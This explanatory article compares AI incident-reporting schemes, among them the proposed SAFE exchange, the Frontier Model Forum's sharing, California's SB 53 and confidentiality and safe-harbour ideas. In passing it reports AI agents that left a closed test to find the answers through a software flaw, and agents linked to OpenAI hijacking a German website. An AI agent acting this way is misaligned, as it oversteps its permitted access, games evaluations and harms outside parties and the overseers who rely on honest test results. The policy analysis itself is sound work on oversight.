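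A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would be open to more organisations. It would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected and look for safeguards that fail repeatedly. Its reviews would cover the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people running it, much as critics of failure-mode lists want. Contributors from organisations including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced on 4 August that the draft was open for public comment.

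The announcement only proposes a service. It promises "timely" warnings without giving a number of days, and it does not list the events that organisations should report. The term "AI security incident" clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it less clearly covers the visa forms, which involved no break-in.

SAFE could still become a good place to publish shared failure-mode sheets. Its founders want to publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings, which would fill several rows of a sheet. They model it on NASA's aviation reporting system, but pilots who use that system get limited immunity from the regulator. A private group can keep a report confidential, but it cannot promise that a regulator won't fine the company that sent it.

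### Seven choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that any reporting system has to make. The table shows these choices for California's law and the two industry schemes.

| Choice | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft |
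|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Evidence for policy, and accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public to the state | Member companies to one another | Organisations to a neutral body |
| Type of incident | Safety, and theft of weights | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security |
| Level of risk | Mostly actual harm | Mostly before any harm | Incidents and near misses |
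| Enforcement | Mandatory for frontier developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Unclear | Confidential |
| After a report | State reviews it; yearly summary from 2027 | Members improve their own safeguards | Warnings, guidance and tests |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to help people learn from failures and to hold companies to account, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. Someone who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. They suggest running separate systems, as in aviation, where the US regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. AI needs fewer, and could reasonably start with one mandatory channel for serious harm and one confidential channel for everything else.

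Hoefer points out that the details that make a report useful to other developers could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that disclose voluntarily already attract more attention than those that don't. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and Reuters reported it in September.

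A safe harbour would reduce this disadvantage. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, suggests protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit is a clever way to give companies a financial reason to keep a voluntary promise, but somebody would have to judge whether a company that left out a failure had acted in good faith.

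Legal protection for reporting a failure should be narrow. A court could refuse to accept the report as evidence but still let an injured person obtain the logs and sue over the harm. A company that hid a failure for months and reported it just before the press did should get no protection.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions of what must be reported produce so many reports that regulators miss the serious ones. It would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends a limited law, arguing that it leaves companies room to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks.

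The worry about the volume of reports is justified. If tasks were flagged at the 0.063% rate from OpenAI's simulated coding work, a developer running a million real tasks a day would have 630 flags daily. Writing a report on each, at an hour per report, would take about 80 full-time staff, and few regulators could read that many reports.

But a company could meet a duty to report near misses without filing a separate report for each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which could combine many events, and a short first notice when a company is still containing the damage. A developer could send a quarterly table with the failure-mode number, the number of failures and the number of runs, and write a full report only for a new kind of failure or one with serious consequences. The 630 daily flags might then fill a dozen rows. A shared format would save the most work here, because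 a regulator could add up the same row from several companies.

The duty to report should also not depend on a company's own assessment of the risk unless the law sets minimum standards for that assessment. Arnold and Llerena note that a company could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less carefully.

California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own requirements, if the federal standards are at least as strict and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards and then failed to meet them would break California law. This could in principle make wider, voluntary federal guidance binding, but a company would have little reason to choose it over California's narrower duty.

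Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish a yearly anonymised, combined summary of the incidents it has reviewed. It can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites members of the public to report incidents too, but they will not be able to read the developers' reports.

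Secrecy is useful while a software flaw is still unfixed, and companies will write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports. However, so few companies build frontier models that a summary vague enough to hide which one was involved may be too vague to learn from. Arnold and Llerena also credit outside experts with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face incident. Those experts could ask them only because both companies had described the incident publicly.

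A regulator could keep the company's report confidential and publish a failure-mode sheet based on it. For the Hugging Face incident, the sheet could describe an agent that leaves a closed test to find the answers, and give a safe way to test for the same behaviour. It would not need to name OpenAI or the software flaw its agents used.
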